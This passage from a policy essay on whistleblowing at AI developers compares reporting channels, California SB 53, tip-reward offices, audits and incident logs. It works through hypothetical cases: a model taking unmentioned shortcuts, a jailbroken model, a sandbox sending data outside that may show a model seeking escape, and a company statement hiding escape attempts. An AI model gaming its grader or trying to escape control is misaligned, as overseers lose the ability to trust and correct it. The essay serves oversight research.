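Her team lead and the company's alignment researchers would understand her report, and whoever runs the training could stop it the same day. Compliance staff would have to consult those researchers. She probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, so California law would protect her only if ignoring the rise broke a law, for example because the company promised in its safety framework to investigate such changes. She should read the framework before she escalates.

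### The red-teamer whose results don't match

The red-teamer got a model to help with a cyberattack in 30 of 150 attempts. In its system card, the company reports that the model refused 97% of such requests. Both figures could be right, because the company may have tested a later version or used easier requests. To find out, he has to question the people who decide whether to rehire him, and his contract ends next month.

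California's whistleblower laws don't protect him because he isn't an employee. He can use the company's anonymous hotline while he works there, but if only three people ran the test, the company could easily guess who complained. The evaluators who produced the published figure would understand his question at once. Whoever approved the system card could correct it, and the Attorney General could sue if the figure violated SB 53.

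Nathan Labenz faced a similar choice as an outside tester of GPT-4 in late 2022. He recalls the episode in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, on Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI gave testers a version it expected to refuse harmful requests, but they easily broke its safeguards. The staff he dealt with would not answer his questions, so he asked friends in AI safety for advice and then went to a board member. OpenAI removed him from the programme on the grounds that he had talked to outsiders.

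Labenz had no salary or equity at stake, which made it easier for him to speak. A few weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT with better safeguards than he had expected, and he concluded that the company's silence had given him a worse impression than the facts justified. This is only his account, but it suggests that a company can prevent some escalations by answering a tester's questions.

### The security engineer and the unexplained traffic

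The security engineer notices a sandbox sending small amounts of data to an address outside the company. She suspects the model started it and tells the network engineer on call. He blocks the address and closes the ticket as a configuration fault, and nobody opens an incident record.

She spoke up promptly, but to someone who could block an address and had no authority over the training run. The alignment researchers, who could have worked out whether the model had been looking for a way to escape, never saw the ticket. The weak step is therefore getting her report to the people who could interpret it. She is probably a covered employee, but a single blocked connection is unlikely to count as a specific and substantial danger. A checkbox on the ticket that sends a copy to the alignment team would be the most useful channel for her.

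### The policy writer and the false sentence

The company's public safety document says evaluators found no attempts by the model to escape human control. The policy writer who drafted that sentence later reads the full test summary, which records such attempts in 4 of 200 runs, but she tells nobody for a week.

Her case is the easiest for an outsider to understand, because a lawyer with no technical training can compare the sentence with the summary. She also has the strongest legal position of the four, because a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53, though misstating the results of a flattery test probably wouldn't.

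Reporting is still the step most likely to fail, because she wrote the sentence, her manager approved it, and only three people have seen both the summary and the draft. Her least risky first move is to propose a correction, which lets everyone treat the sentence as a mistake. If her manager refuses in writing, she has evidence that the company knows the statement is false.

### Which channel suits whom

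| Role | Manager and colleagues | Hotline or Compliance | California Attorney General | Outside evaluator | Confidential advice service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning engineer | Best first step: they understand and can stop the run | Has to ask technical staff | Probably no protection, and hard for lawyers to follow | Would understand, but can't stop the run | Useful, if slow |
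| Contract red-teamer | Can explain the discrepancy, but may not renew his contract | Best first step, until his contract ends | Can act on a false statement, but he has no protection | Would understand, but he has no protection | Useful for learning which discrepancies are normal |
| Security engineer | Best first step, if the report reaches alignment staff | Can pass it to alignment staff, but slowly | Protects her only if the danger is serious enough | Would understand, but can't stop the run | Too slow for live traffic |
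| Policy writer | Can correct the document, but approved it | Can take the matter past her manager | Best outside option: can understand, protect and act | Could check the figure | Little need, since she knows it is false |

California's whistleblower laws protect none of the four for going to an outside evaluator or the press.

### Expert advice before a report

Like the reinforcement learning engineer, many insiders doubt their own judgment. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that about half the respondents to an AIWI survey of insiders had little confidence in their ability to assess risks. A senior member of one company's safety staff called this lack of confidence an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. The share is uncertain because Koch did not say how many people answered, and AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own network.

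OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced a service for people in this position. OAISIS has since become AIWI, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how the service works:

1. The employee submits a question through anonymous software, leaving out confidential details and anything that identifies her or her employer.
2. Staff help her refine it and choose independent experts, who must agree to keep it confidential.
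3. The experts answer through the service, which can take several weeks, and she can ask follow-up questions.
4. She decides what to do next. The service deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

The engineer might ask how large a rise in unmentioned shortcuts should make a team pause a training run. If she keeps the question vague enough to be safe, the answer may be too general to use, and it may arrive after the run has ended. But she could still apply a late answer to the next run, and if she learned that such increases are usually harmless, she would spare her colleagues a false alarm.

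*Launching Third Opinion* acknowledges that a court could also force the service to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, which is one reason it tells people to leave out confidential information. A developer could avoid both problems by naming a few alignment researchers on other teams who would answer an employee's questions without telling her manager. They could read the actual transcripts and reply within a day, though she would have to trust them not to reveal her name.

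### Protection for contractors, evaluators and visa holders

The legal changes that Ganz and Koch recommend would help the red-teamer most. These changes would protect contractors, the staff of outside evaluators, people who help a whistleblower and people whom an employer suspects of whistleblowing. They would explicitly cover warnings that employees give as part of their jobs. Compensation would include lost equity. Workers whose visas depend on their employer could stay in the country temporarily if there was reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported had occurred.

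The guide also recommends that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would help safety evaluators, for whom the timing of a dismissal otherwise proves little. But an evaluator who reports every week would always be within the 90 days, so the company would always need strong evidence, such as dated records of poor work, to dismiss her. The presumption would especially help the red-teamer if it also covered decisions not to renew a contract, since companies seldom record why they let a contract lapse.

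Protecting more people could mean that more of them take trade secrets out of the company. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators have to weigh this risk, but still prefers the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act to SB 53 because the federal act covers more workers and more kinds of disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggests reducing the risk with a designated government hotline or office that can handle sensitive information securely. Ganz and Koch also don't ask American legislators to protect disclosures to the press, a protection they consider unprecedented in US law. Their proposals would therefore protect people who take secrets to officials but not people who take them to the press.

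### A government office that pays for tips

Beri and Baker propose a single office to receive and investigate tips about AI companies. To make people more willing to speak, the office would let them report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform and give them a share of any resulting fine. It could also include an advice body to help potential whistleblowers recognise a violation by telling them whether they have reasonable cause to suspect one. If the office were well staffed, whistleblowers could connect with investigators more easily.

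Rewards work only if the fines are large. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. That roughly matches the loss in the mildest dismissal example given earlier, but an engineer whose next job came without equity would lose about $700,000. If her tip had a one in four chance of producing a fine, the fine would have to be about $9.3 million for the expected reward to cover that loss. If a danger breaks no law, there is no fine to share, so even generous rewards would do little for the reinforcement learning engineer.

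An office that pays for tips will also receive many bad ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Its whistleblower team has 30 to 50 employees, so even with 50, each would have to handle about two tips every working day. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be fined whether or not they do. This addresses the harm to innocent companies, but true tips would still be delayed. An AI office could shorten that delay by starting with tips from people whose lawyers had confirmed where they worked.

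Rewards might also discourage people who would otherwise report out of a sense of duty. At least 87% of Beri and Baker's 30 famous whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and a reward could make such people look greedy to their colleagues. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report, although the evidence on whether they weaken moral motives is conflicting. Larger rewards under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits without making the cases weaker. On balance, rewards probably increase reporting, and an office could let people decline the money.

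Agencies' shortage of technical staff may be harder to fix. No respondent to AIWI's survey was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. Ganz and Koch say that agencies need ready access to AI experts, but few agencies could match the salaries these experts earn at developers. Ganz and Koch also say that agencies should follow the EU's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give a substantive response.

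Congress could partly solve this by placing government evaluators inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues report the SAFE AI Act would do. An employee could then take her concern to an official who already knew the model. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations instead. Their staff might understand her concern equally well, but these organisations aren't government authorities, so California's current laws probably wouldn't protect her if she told them.

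### Reviewers who interview staff in private

The policy writer would find it easier to answer a question than to start a complaint. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, partly by interviewing staff. It cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. The paper suggests combining the large accounting firms, which know how to conduct such reviews but have little experience of advanced AI, with evaluators such as METR, for which the reverse is true.

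Private interviews can't hide which employee reported a false sentence in a document if only three people could have known it was false. A reviewer could protect the employee better by requesting the test records behind every figure and finding in the document. A routine check would then reveal the discrepancy, and the company would have no reason to look for an informant.

The paper acknowledges that staff who expect reviewers to read their messages may stop writing things down, or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. A developer can limit this by requiring written reasons for decisions such as a launch or the closing of an incident, and by having reviewers treat a missing record as a breach. Interviews can recover some of what people chose not to write. Reviewers could also leak secrets. To reduce that risk, a developer can log what they open and have them read the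 most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

The external safety auditors that developers are due to hire by 31 December could do similar work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to this, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The agreement follows a September commitment that *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as part of a self-regulatory approach, so a company would probably break no law by refusing to let its auditors interview staff alone. Auditors who depend on the company for future work may also hesitate to insist on such interviews, because corporate auditors who exposed fraud often lost the client. The safety auditors would be in a stronger position if the board's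 safety committee hired them and received their findings directly.

### A duty to log incidents

In the security engineer's case, the company could make the report automatic, so that it wouldn't depend on whether she felt able to speak. Software would open an incident record whenever a training run contacted an outside address, send it to the security and alignment teams, and require a written reason before anyone closed it. If these records reached the right researcher 90% of the time, and that researcher recognised the problem half the time, the chance of an effective report would rise from 8% to 45%.

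California, New York and Illinois have all enacted incident reporting rules for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require incident reports and outside audits, but the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Reports to a government can reasonably be limited to serious events, but an internal log needs a much lower threshold, because a connection that an engineer blocks in time may be the first sign of a serious fault even though it harms nobody.

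A company's lawyers may dislike such a log. *Third-party compliance reviews* warns that records showing a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond could help prove negligence in court. Employees might therefore describe incidents vaguely or avoid recording them. Automatic records reduce this problem for network traffic, because nobody has to decide whether to write one. They work less well for the reinforcement learning engineer, since someone has to judge what counts as a shortcut. But the company could automatically record every change to a grader and have a model estimate the rate of unmentioned shortcuts before and after each change. For published results, it could keep a record linking each figure to the test and model version behind it, so the red-teamer could answer his question without accusing anyone.

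The log could also fill with so many false alarms that staff start closing records without reading them. To guard against this, an alignment researcher could re-examine a random 5% of closed records. If staff had wrongly closed 20 serious cases in a year, she would have a 64% chance of picking at least one. Re-examining 10% would raise that chance to 88%.
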